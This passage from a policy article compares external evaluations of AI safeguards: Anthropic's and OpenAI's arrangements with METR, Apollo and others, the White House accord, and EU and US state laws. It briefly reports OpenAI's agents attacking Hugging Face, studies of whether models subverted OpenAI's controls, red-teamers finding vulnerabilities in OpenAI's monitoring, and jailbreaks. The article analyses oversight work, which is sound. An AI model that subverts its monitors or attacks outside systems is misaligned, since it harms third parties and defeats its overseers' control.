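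SecureBio, the evaluator whose work is closest to misuse safeguards, has weaker rights than METR. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It belongs to the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, in which evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Narrow redactions like those METR accepted would keep dangerous biological details secret without giving Anthropic control over the conclusions.

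### OpenAI's more limited version

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

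In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". They are not primarily a test of whether customers can jailbreak the product. Apollo, for example, will examine four claims about whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's controls and whether anyone would notice. A favourable report from Apollo would be reassuring about the danger of subversion, but it would be little evidence that the safeguards could stop a criminal with a clever prompt.

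OpenAI's terms are also more restrictive than Anthropic's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can talk to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

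Von Arx is right that this isn't what most people would call employee-like access. The difference may matter less for checking a specific claim, since OpenAI says assessors can get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. Informal messages and conversations are more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to ask about.

Apollo has also accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a classifier was off in one product for a week, Apollo would need to find the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

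A shortage of time limits what outsiders can find, even with good access. When researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they had a total of six days on site, Mother Jones reports. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In a later project, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Apollo's four months is much longer than either.

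Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. That is a good reason to bring evaluators in early. For jailbreaks, however, early access can't replace a test of the launch version, which is what criminals will attack. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

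### The June order and the White House accord

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Ten days later, the government used compulsory export controls against Fable 5, so developers can't assume they will face only voluntary review.

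The order also provided for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. A clearinghouse can help people share information about weaknesses, but someone else still has to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

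- Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor assesses whether the controls and detection systems work.
- An independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Officials met the companies on 3 December to discuss putting it into practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by the January date. CNA lists no milestone for the clearinghouse.

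Oddly, companies must hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. Auditors could use that month to argue for stricter standards, or they could find that their new client has already written easy ones. It is unclear from the four layers whether anyone outside the company will see the audit reports.

Government policy may change again soon. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in about early February, 120 days after its creation on 4 October. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If it decided that an exaggerated claim about safeguards was deceptive, companies would have a strong reason to describe their tests precisely.

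### What each judge can do

The table compares these arrangements with the developer's own review and with government testing.

| Judge | Who chooses the scope | What it can see | What it may publish | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Everything | Whatever it chooses, within the law | Yes |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic agrees a narrow task | Material for that task | Findings that Anthropic approves | None announced |
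| METR at Anthropic | Agreed access, covering risks, incidents and practices | Nearly as much as Anthropic's risk staff | Its own findings, with narrow redactions | None announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed with OpenAI; four claims | Selected models, records and staff | Two reports, with redactions | None announced |
| Government institute, such as AISI | Agreed with the developer | Whatever the developer provides | What its agreements allow | None of its own, though its government may act |
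| Auditor under the accord | Not specified beyond the four layers | Not specified | Not specified | Only by persuading the board committee |

Among outsiders, only governments can stop a release against the developer's wishes. An institute such as AISI is more independent than a hired firm because it doesn't need the developer's business. But it still depends on the developer's cooperation, which Anthropic reportedly withheld from AISI in September.

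Commercial evaluators face a more familiar conflict, since a firm that displeases a client may lose the next contract. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, Accenture could not have other significant business with the company it evaluates. Nonprofits have some ties to AI companies too. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and free tokens for running the models. Free tokens are a smaller conflict than a consulting contract, but METR couldn't do much of its work if the companies withdrew them.

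An audit can be sound even if the company being audited pays for it. Companies pay their financial auditors, but laws and professional bodies set the rules for those audits, and an auditor who signs off on false accounts can face penalties. Evaluators of AI safeguards, by contrast, mostly work under terms they negotiated with the company they are judging.

### What the laws require

Legislators could decide the scope of these reviews. Four legal texts partly do so, but none sets a minimum number of hours or attempts for attacks on a safeguard.

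The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers who sign it to make their safeguards robust against attacks such as jailbreaks. They must send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, describing the safeguards and explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code calls for adequate time and resources but leaves the amount of attack effort to judgement.

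The public may see much less than the AI Office. Developers publish a summary of the report if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Developers do not need the AI Office's approval before a model goes on sale, but under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it.

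California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate and how they use third parties to check. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that it had used none. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

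SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This rule is easier to enforce when a developer states a number of hours, which an investigator could check in server logs, than when it uses a phrase like "extensive red-teaming".

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, with redactions where necessary, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Such reporting rules may reveal little about jailbreaks, because California's definition of an incident mainly covers harm that has already happened and models that escape control. A universal jailbreak that a researcher found and nobody misused would not normally count.

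Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal about safeguards will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check a company's work only against its written plan, a developer that promised ten hours of attacks and completed ten would pass, while one that promised 3,000 and completed 2,500 would fail.
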